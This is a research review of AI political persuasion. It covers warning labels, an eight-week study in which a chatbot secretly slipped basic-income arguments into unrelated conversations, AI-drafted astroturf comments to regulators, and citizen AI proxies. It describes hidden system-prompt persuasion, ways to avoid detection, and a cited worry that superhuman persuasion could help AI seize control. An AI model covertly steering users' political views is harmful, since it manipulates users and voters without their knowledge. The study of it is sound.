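Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, and argue that research on attitudes may therefore be a misleading guide to behaviour. That finding is weak evidence because the eight strategies' effects on signing were all within 7.5 percentage points of one another, so even a real correlation would have been hard to detect.

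Signing a petition during a paid survey takes little effort, and nearly all the causes were charitable or progressive. The experiments don't show that AI could get people to vote, or that it would do as well for a conservative campaign. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence so far of such persuasion outside studies.

### Do warnings help?

The election experiments by Lin and colleagues could not show how much a warning protects people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) measured this by including a comparison group that received no warning. In its two experiments, with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a short paragraph before talking to an AI. The paragraph explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can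 instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The AI then argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions, usually against the participant's view.

The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In absolute terms the benefit was modest, averaging about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some participants were also told which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference. The warning is only a paragraph, so it takes almost no effort to display, and it did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general.

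A warning could do harm, though, if the AI is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up. Before the conversation, some participants read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added true but selective facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with either the Democrat Nancy Pelosi (shown to Republicans) or Donald Trump (shown to Democrats).

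This version reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who gave up their misconception entirely fell from 34% to 22%. Participants who read it wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison described the same chatbot as biased in opposite directions depending on the reader, so the warning did not help people judge whether its arguments were sound. It made them resist corrections that were mostly accurate, though economists' consensus is open to more dispute on some of the six topics than on others.

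DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a nonpartisan caution that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it and that people should not treat them as the final word on contested questions. It had no detectable effect, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general warning cut persuasion by about half. The wording may explain the difference, since only Orchinik and Rand told people that an AI might be trying to manipulate them. If so, their warning would probably weaken accurate corrections too. The subject matter may also explain it, if a general warning makes people doubt one-sided arguments on contested issues but not well-supported facts, which would be close to ideal.

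Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on accurate corrections. Their finding about general trust is only indirect evidence, because someone can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss a particular answer. A direct test would show people the same warning before either a true correction or a misleading argument. If the warning halved the effect of both, it would make people harder to persuade but no better at telling accurate claims from misleading ones.

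Restricting the AI may be a more selective remedy than warning its users. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories. Models told to give only accurate information were far less effective at promoting the theories. But an operator who wants to mislead people has no reason to give that instruction, and a chatbot that followed it could still mislead by leaving things out.

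## An eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion

The company that runs a popular chatbot is better placed to mislead people than any campaign, because it can change the system prompt for every user at once without telling anyone. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Users noticed because the remarks had so little to do with their questions. A more careful owner might have a chatbot raise the owner's favoured arguments only where they seem relevant, and users might never find out.

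Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested the careful version of hidden persuasion on 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, released in November 2026. The hidden arguments barely changed people's opinions, while a single open argument changed them about ten times as much. How worrying this result is depends on why the hidden arguments had so little effect.

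### How the experiment worked

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They gave participants a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, voice and file uploads. Those who already used another assistant could personalize the new one with a document describing their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. This gave them time to get used to it, whereas people in earlier persuasion experiments had used an unfamiliar chatbot only once.

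In early August the researchers randomly assigned the 3,160 active participants to three groups.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Secretly argued against the user's view | Neutral topic |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Neutral topic |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the user's view |

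The arguments were about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, employed or not. Velez and colleagues chose this topic to give persuasion a good chance of working. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm views, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have some interest in the idea. OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied such payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

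The assistant had a hidden instruction to wait for a conversation that already touched on subjects like these, then briefly make the case for one side. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. A second model checked whether each insertion sounded forced, and the software deleted forced closing paragraphs before the user saw them.

Suppose a user who opposes basic income asks for help choosing between two jobs, one in a warehouse that is bringing in robots. The assistant compares the pay and the commute, then mentions that some people propose a basic income for workers in her position, which would give them time to retrain. If the user supported basic income, the assistant might instead mention what it would cost. Both remarks could be true, but they are manipulation in the wide sense because the user doesn't know that anyone is trying to change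 her mind.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

At the end, everyone answered three questions about basic income on five-point scales. They then had the conversation shown in the table's last column and answered the same questions again. The first set of answers measures the stealth effect, and the second measures the overt effect.

| Measure | Stealth, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
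|---|---|---|
| Effect in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of error for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The stealth effect is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never read anything about basic income. It is only just distinguishable from zero. For the third row, the researchers treated the $1,500 question as a ballot measure and counted neutral answers as votes against. They chose this calculation after seeing the data, and the 1-point stealth result could easily be due to chance.

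The weekly surveys showed no sign that small nudges add up, which is one fear about everyday chatbots. The stealth group did not differ detectably from the others in any of the seven surveys. However, the surveys included only one question about basic income, and each could have missed an effect as small as the one measured at the end.

The hidden argument worked somewhat better on opponents of basic income, who heard the case for it (0.057 SD), than on supporters, who heard the case against (0.022 SD). The assistant fitted in arguments for the policy more easily. When it argued against the policy, it raised the subject less often and often conceded the benefits before expressing doubts. The overt conversation showed the reverse pattern, moving supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD. Supporters could evidently be persuaded, so the hidden argument's weak effect on them probably reflects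 what the assistant wrote.

### How many people the message reached

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. So they added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest, and later put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. All three groups received both additions, so the comparison remained fair.

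The share of participants who had seen the subject mentioned rose to 60% by the end. The researchers estimate that reaching that many people without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the additions, the other 40% never saw it mentioned, although the researchers were paying participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Other political subjects would have offered even fewer chances to persuade. Immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion for 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. An owner who wanted to use this method to change views on abortion would almost never have a natural chance to do so.

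### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

If lack of exposure were the only problem, the people the message reached should have changed their minds about as much as the overt group did. The researchers could check this by division.

For this purpose, a bare mention of basic income doesn't count as exposure. The assistant has to have argued the side it was assigned. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. In a group of 100 people, the instruction therefore reached about 51 who would not otherwise have heard the argument. If it had no effect on the rest, those 51 must account for the whole average effect:

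0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is about a fifth of the overt effect. If the people reached had moved by 0.36 SD, the average for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found. Limited reach therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion, and the remaining factor of about five needs another explanation.

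In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled only 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Users may also have skimmed those sentences, since they had asked about something else.

The overt and stealth effects were also measured after different delays. The survey measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, whereas a stealth user may have read her last remark about basic income weeks earlier. In the 24 hours before the final survey, about a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for the subject. Among them, the effect on people reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. Among those with an opening in the previous week, it was 0.087 SD. These groups depend on when people chose to chat, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the British experiments, in which most of the initial effect faded within a month.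 If the overt effect here had faded equally fast, it would have been about 0.14 SD a month later, and the gap between the overt and stealth effects would be much smaller. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

More exposure might have made the persuasion more effective, although Velez and colleagues found no evidence of this. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would provide. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. However, if the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups should have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which is too little for this experiment to detect reliably.

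A smaller test in the third week, before the main treatment, is perhaps more informative. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. A similar hidden instruction made it present social media favourably to a randomly chosen group, while the others received a balanced account. The slanted version shifted opinions by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. So the assistant could persuade people without telling them when the conversation was about the subject itself, much as it is when a voter asks a chatbot about a candidate. A chatbot's owner would probably gain more from slanting answers to such questions than from slipping remarks into conversations about job offers.

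### What it costs to reach a voter

Kalla had already worked on the difference between reaching people and persuading them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) builds on John Zaller's account of persuasion, in which a person must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Laboratory experiments measure acceptance because they pay people to receive the message, whereas a campaign has to pay both to reach people and to persuade them.

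Chen and colleagues calculate the cost of persuading one voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the chance that reaching her changes her mind. In a survey experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive on college fees for illegal immigrants. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points a month later. To measure the cost of reaching people, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, some offering a $1 reward.

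| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta advertisement for a chatbot | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's estimated cost per persuaded voter is lower only because the calculation treats the two methods differently. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real life, where people aren't paid to watch. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its entire effect. With the median answer, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect were half as large outside the survey,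 its cost would rise to between $96 and $147. The researchers acknowledge this uneven treatment, which favors the chatbot. Their later tests found newer chatbots more persuasive than advertisements, which would lower the chatbot's cost, though probably not to $7.

Getting enough people to talk to the chatbot is difficult. Of 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, 73 sent it at least two messages. At that rate, an advertisement shown to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or roughly four votes for every 10,000 people who saw it. A YouTube campaign reaching 42 million people would produce an estimated 21,000 votes, or five per 10,000. Under these assumptions, the two methods produce votes at similar rates because the chatbot persuades more strongly than the YouTube campaign but reaches far fewer people.

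A chatbot's owner doesn't face these costs, because its audience has already arrived. It does risk losing that audience.

### What users noticed

Users in the stealth group agreed somewhat more than the control group that the assistant felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). Each effect was at least three times as large as the change in their opinions about basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that secret persuasion could drive customers away.

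That is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. Each effect is less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale, so most users probably noticed nothing. Their trust in the platform did not measurably fall, and they sent about as many messages as the control group. The payment for ten conversations a week may have kept some of them from leaving. But participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary customers.

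The overt conversation was far more conspicuous. People who had it rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. A chatbot's owner therefore faces a trade-off, because arguing at greater length would probably persuade more people but also alert more of them. Outsiders could detect even a subtle campaign by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

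### How often people bring up politics themselves

A chatbot's owner can slant answers to political questions only when users ask them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures on how often users of one large chatbot do so, based on 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last full week of September.

| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
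| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Requests for a recommendation on how to vote | 0.01% |

The last figure amounts to about 25 conversations in the whole sample. It may be too high, since EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes it as the upper end of Anthropic's margin of error. The researchers searched users' messages on the experimental platform for candidates' names and election terms, and found that 0.74% of conversations during the treatment period were about the midterms.

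Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures as evidence that opportunities for political persuasion are rare. That is fair for September, but people ask about politics more as a vote approaches. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The election share had risen tenfold in about five weeks. The experiment ended on 28 September, before most of that increase, so it missed the days when persuasion has the least time to fade before the vote.

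Comparisons with the previous election are less clear. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related activity at under 0.5% of use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the vote. Those figures include businesses that build products on Claude, while the 2026 figures cover only the consumer app.

The share of conversations about a topic is also easy to mistake for the share of people who discuss it. Someone who has eight conversations a week and talks about elections in 0.51% of them will do so about once every six months, but one conversation may be enough to influence a vote. In the experiment, basic income came up in 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations but reached 60% of its members. Anthropic's low figures are therefore compatible with Pew's finding that 8% of American adults use chatbots for election information.

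*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, Anthropic's analysis of its usage data from August 2026, found that most users wanted information, not recommendations. It also found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in contests that attract little attention, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters know least about these contests, so they are least likely to resist a slanted answer, and few journalists are likely to be checking what chatbots write about them.

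### What a determined owner could do

Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Most Americans had never had to defend an opinion on basic income the way they had on abortion or Donald Trump. The researchers paid people to keep chatting and nudged them towards economics. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. They also point out that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and that such people's attitudes are hard to change.

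The researchers also limited the assistant's persuasiveness by changing only the system prompt and deliberately keeping the instruction mild. An AI company could also use post-training to make its model more persuasive, which worked well on small models in the British experiments. It could have the assistant search slanted sources, so that its answers would favor one side without the assistant adding any arguments of its own. It could also have the assistant leave out inconvenient facts, which users would be less likely to notice than the sentences added in this experiment.

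A real company would also have had more than four weeks to win people's trust, since some people will use one assistant for years. Participants who trusted the platform before the treatment moved by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021 SD, but the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment did not use the most capable models available. The default was DeepSeek V3.2, and only 28% of participants switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 during the treatment. But weak models are probably not the main reason for the result, because in a separate test on Prolific, one open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

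An owner with a political aim would also push everyone in the same direction, whereas the AI in this experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. Suppose a fifth of voters use one assistant, and it persuades one in a hundred of them to switch from no to yes on a ballot measure. The measure gains 0.2 percentage points of the vote, which changes the gap between the two sides by 0.4 points. Few votes are close enough for that to change the result, but some are. The true effect in the experiment could be zero or nearly four times the estimate, so this example shows only why a small average effect isn't automatically harmless.

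### The case against panic, and the reply

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argued before these results appeared that laboratory findings were causing too much alarm. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI has become very good at changing minds in conversation, but thinks it may be much harder to turn this ability into real-world influence. The experiment supports him, since hidden persuasion produced about a tenth of the effect of a single survey conversation, even with a capable model, a favourable subject and a paid audience.

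He also stresses that persuasion, unlike manipulation, gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. This is less reassuring here, because users in the stealth group could inspect the arguments they read but not why they were being shown them.

Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that the nightmare of AI swinging elections through mass persuasion "isn't even close". He worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. A chatbot whose owners secretly use it for political ends could add to that loss without changing any votes, and Grok's remarks about South Africa might have done so.

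The best reply to Simon is in Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026). Linch agrees that AI's social influence is within the human range today, but expects that it could soon far exceed that of the best humans. He thinks it could then help AI systems take control from people, or leave the public with false beliefs and badly considered preferences when good judgement matters most. Evidence from 2026 models given a mild instruction cannot rule this out.

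The experiment is still relevant to how a superhuman persuader might influence people. Greater skill would not by itself make people talk about abortion while planning a holiday, so a system with a mass audience would still have to wait for the topic to come up, or raise it and risk being detected. It might be far more persuasive in 54 words, though. And a system trying to influence a minister or a laboratory director would need only that person's attention, which it may already have for several hours a day.

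For ordinary elections, the more immediate gap in the evidence is the final week before the vote. Nobody has yet randomly assigned voters to a quietly slanted assistant while they were asking it about the candidates on their own ballot. Such an experiment would be hard to justify ethically because it could change a real result, but a company would not need anyone's approval to slant its assistant this way.

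## AI-written letters, comments and opinions

Hidden persuasion had little effect in the eight-week experiment partly because users rarely raised the relevant subject. Someone who asks an AI to help her write to a councillor has already raised the subject, and she will sign the letter. A slanted draft could change the writer's own opinion as well as mislead the councillor.

### Writing with a biased assistant

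*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of the effect on writers. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page resembling a Reddit discussion. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. For about half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society; for the others, that it is bad. The researchers had to repeat the instruction throughout the text because GPT-3 otherwise tended to follow the opinion the writer had already expressed.

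Independent judges then labelled each sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect, since 11.5% of the sentences came entirely from the assistant, and the effect on the text was still 0.34 standard deviations among people who spent four to six minutes writing, compared with 0.5 overall.

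The writers' own opinions changed less than their posts did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The favourable assistant's effect on opinions was 0.22 SD, and the critical assistant's was 0.19 SD. Only 10% of people whose views the assistant supported noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. These two percentages are rough because the researchers asked people about their earlier views only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced their answers.

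Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and several of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose AI assistant suggested text favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help, and their opinions moved less.

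The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased AI assistant shifted from their earlier opinions toward the AI's side, while those who wrote unaided did not. Most people with the assistant called it reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

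### Why writing might change the writer's mind

One proposed explanation is that people come to believe what they have written. According to self-perception theory, someone without a firm opinion works out what she thinks partly by observing what she does. If she has just typed three arguments for standardised tests, she concludes that she must favour the tests. Cognitive dissonance would produce the same result, because a person who is uncomfortable with a gap between her essay and her opinion can close it by changing her opinion. Williams-Ceci also mentions biased scanning, in which the arguments for one side come to mind more easily afterwards.

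The experiments fit these explanations better than they fit ordinary persuasion. In Jakesch and colleagues' data, the posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the arguments had been gradually convincing the writers, the posts should have leaned further as they went on. Co-writing also had more effect than reading the same arguments in a list.

However, roughly 30% of the people who had the assistant in the standardised-test experiment accepted none of its words, and their opinions still shifted. They can't have persuaded themselves by copying its sentences, but suggestions they read and rejected may still have changed what they wrote, which biased scanning explains most easily. A cleaner test would show the same suggestions to people who only watch someone else's essay appear. If the act of writing matters, their opinions should shift much less than the writer's.

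In the second experiment, people who were warned about the bias, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, shifted their views as much as people who got no warning. Orchinik and Rand's warning, by contrast, had roughly halved the effect of a conversation with a persuasive AI. Perhaps a warning helps people discount an opponent's arguments but does little against sentences they regard as their own. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because 1,097 people divided among several groups are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

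These results probably overstate how much a drafting tool would change the mind of someone writing to an official. The researchers chose the topics, and many participants may have had no settled view on them. The tenant who wants a safer street crossing already has a view, so a draft is unlikely to turn her against the crossing. It could more easily change her view of the details, such as whether to blame speeding drivers or a cut in the council's road budget. She would also probably have a chatbot write the whole letter, which neither study tested. If people are persuaded by the effort they put into writing, a letter she requested with a two-line prompt may hardly affect her views.

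### What a letter tells an official

Politicians have long treated mail as a sign of public feeling because people who make the effort to write a letter presumably care about the issue. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell tested whether AI could imitate such mail. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters to produce more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

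In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the researchers report that legislators replied to the AI's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than to human-written ones. The gap was about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, with no clear difference on guns, health or education. Legislators spotted some mistakes, such as an email in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father, an error that today's models would rarely make.

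The experiment suggests that most offices had no working filter for machine-written mail, even from a model as early as GPT-3. A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter or acted on it, since an office may answer everything that looks civil.

Older mass campaigns were easier to detect because they reused the same text. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total. One college student had used a script to submit seven million comments. If an AI worded every comment differently, repeated text would no longer reveal a campaign.

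### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

The best-documented recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set targets for electric ones. The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules 7 to 5.

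GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public-affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

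*California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (Sierra Club, 2026) describes the comments as AI-generated without qualification, which goes further than the evidence. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising messages, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the rules and sent the letter in which 22 state and local officials asked for the investigation.

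It is also unclear how many of the named senders had agreed to send anything. The district contacted 172 of them, and five answered. Two confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Other emails also looked suspicious. One thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and messages from supposedly different people shared one CiviClick address. But Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people. If so, a genuine campaign might have produced the total, since it would have needed only about one message for every 25 people contacted.

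Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant has an incentive to say so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over restrictions on gas appliances. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive even if they weren't the main reason for it.

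Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area also received at least 85 letters from a software company that uses AI, according to Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*. A business group, the Bay Area Council, had paid the company. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when it campaigned against the region's water-heater rules, but the council would not say what the money was for. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the constituents told them they had never written, Takemura reports. CiviClick was also involved there. Some agencies are now considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), which quotes a Bloomberg report.

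The worst part of these cases is the use of people's names without their consent, which screening for AI would miss. A mail-merge program from the 1990s could have fooled the North Carolina commissioners just as well. AI makes the messages more varied, so a forged campaign looks more like thousands of people each deciding to write.

### Help with being heard

Screening could also hurt people who have good reasons to use AI. A night-shift worker may have no time to read a 60-page proposal, and a recent immigrant may know what is wrong with her street but not how to describe it in formal English. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges in *SB 1159* (2026), its analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, that AI helps people draft comments and prepare testimony and may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

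The same analysis describes Objector, a British service that searches planning applications for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact and writes the letter. It can also write a speech for the planning committee. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on the planning process. Most people would have given up sooner, so the service makes the process accessible to more people than the persistent and well advised, whom it had favoured. It also makes opposing new homes much easier, and most of the people who would have lived in those homes don't yet know they have a stake in the decision.

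California's SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, makes it unlawful to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own letters if the number of letters is reasonably consistent with ordinary participation, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, had opposed an earlier version because they thought it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud.

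They had a point about fraud. If Clevinger's denial is true, the new ban on AI forgery would not have applied to the Southern California emails, even those whose supposed senders knew nothing about them. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that AI companies must provide under an earlier act, but according to the committee, that act requires tools for images, audio and video, so a company need not offer one for text. A tool that did work on text would flag the immigrant's honest letter and miss a forgery that a person had typed. Asking a sample of the supposed senders whether they wrote is slower, but it checks directly for forgery.

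### Advocates for those who can pay

The law does little about unequal resources, although the office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote it, presents it as a defence of real Californians against interest groups with "expensive bot armies". A consultant who persuades 20,000 people to send one AI-drafted letter each stays within the law's limit on volume, and few tenants' groups could pay for such a campaign.

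In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) examine unequal access to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. People may differ in whether they can get an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. A free chatbot can give a tenant who wants a road crossing a letter about as good as a lobbyist's, but a developer who opposes the crossing could afford hundreds of agents to read every council agenda, find sympathetic residents and draft a different letter for each of them. Sharp and colleagues also say that widely available agents could let citizens and grassroots groups draft policy proposals and run campaigns they could not otherwise staff. They discuss what could happen and do not measure political influence.

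Some reformers want to give every citizen a standing political agent, and on the platform Habermolt, AI proxies already deliberate without the citizen present. But even with ordinary drafting tools, the people who gain most from AI help may also be the most vulnerable to its flaws. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to depend more on their agents, and so to suffer more when the agents are poor or stop working. Slanted drafts pose a similar risk, because an immigrant who needs help with official English is less able to notice that a letter is milder than the complaint she wanted to make.

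The effect of AI-written letters depends largely on what officials do with them. An agency that counts letters favours whoever can produce the most, while one that looks for new facts and arguments gives a single tenant with a good letter a fair chance. Kreps and Kriner suggest relying less on the volume of mail and more on district polls and frequent town meetings. Polls reach people who would never write, but town meetings favour people who have a free evening and the confidence to speak in public, and those people had the least need for AI drafting tools.

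## Proposals to give every citizen a political AI

Letter-writing tools help people who already know what they want from an official, but many people don't hear about a decision until after the vote. Several writers have proposed giving every citizen an AI proxy that would follow politics for her, advise her how to vote and perhaps vote in her place. Some have also tested how such a proxy might fail.

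### From augmented democracy to political superintelligence

In a 2018 TED talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed replacing politicians with software agents, one for each citizen, an idea he calls augmented democracy. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, quotes a later paper that Hidalgo co-wrote, which contrasts this idea with a single AI politician that listens to everyone. In augmented democracy, each citizen would control her own agent, built from her characteristics, preferences and habits. The agents in that paper were much simpler and used only a few demographic details and people's choices between pairs of policies.

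Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, describe a similar proxy in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. It would learn a voter's preferences from her past votes and conversations. If these made her position on a new ballot question clear, it would not need to consult her. Because voting would take little effort, ballots could contain hundreds of questions and offer more choices than yes or no. In their most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote on laws in a single legislature.

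Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study of voting advice in Japan, has a broader plan, set out in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. By "political superintelligence" he means tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand politics and act on it. His plan has three layers:

- Information: AI would give people reliable answers about politics.
- Representation: each person would have a proxy that monitors council and school board meetings, flags decisions that affect her, claims benefits she is owed and files comments on new rules.
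- Governance: binding rules would stop AI companies from using these systems to gain power.

Hall considers governance the hardest layer. When he asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing else.

### The problem of watching politicians

These proposals respond to an old weakness of representative government. Following a representative's work takes a lot of time, and one voter's attention rarely changes anything. When most people don't pay attention, Hall argues, representatives can follow their own ideology, make deals with interest groups or get lazy. In *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, an interview by Dave Gilson (2026), he adds that small and fairly extreme groups can capture school boards and primaries because so few people take part. Schneier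 and Sanders stress that representatives also learn little about voters, since each person has to express their views on immigration, taxes and healthcare in a single vote.

Hall cites a study by James Snyder and David Strömberg, which found that in places with more newspaper coverage, voters knew more about their representatives and the representatives worked harder. This supports the idea that better monitoring improves government. But newspaper readers all see the same report and can discuss it, which may be part of why politicians fear coverage. Millions of private alerts might not have the same effect.

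A proxy that votes creates a monitoring problem. Journalists and rivals can examine a politician's public votes, but a proxy's votes may be visible only to its owner, who uses it because she has no time to follow politics.

### Values that drift during work

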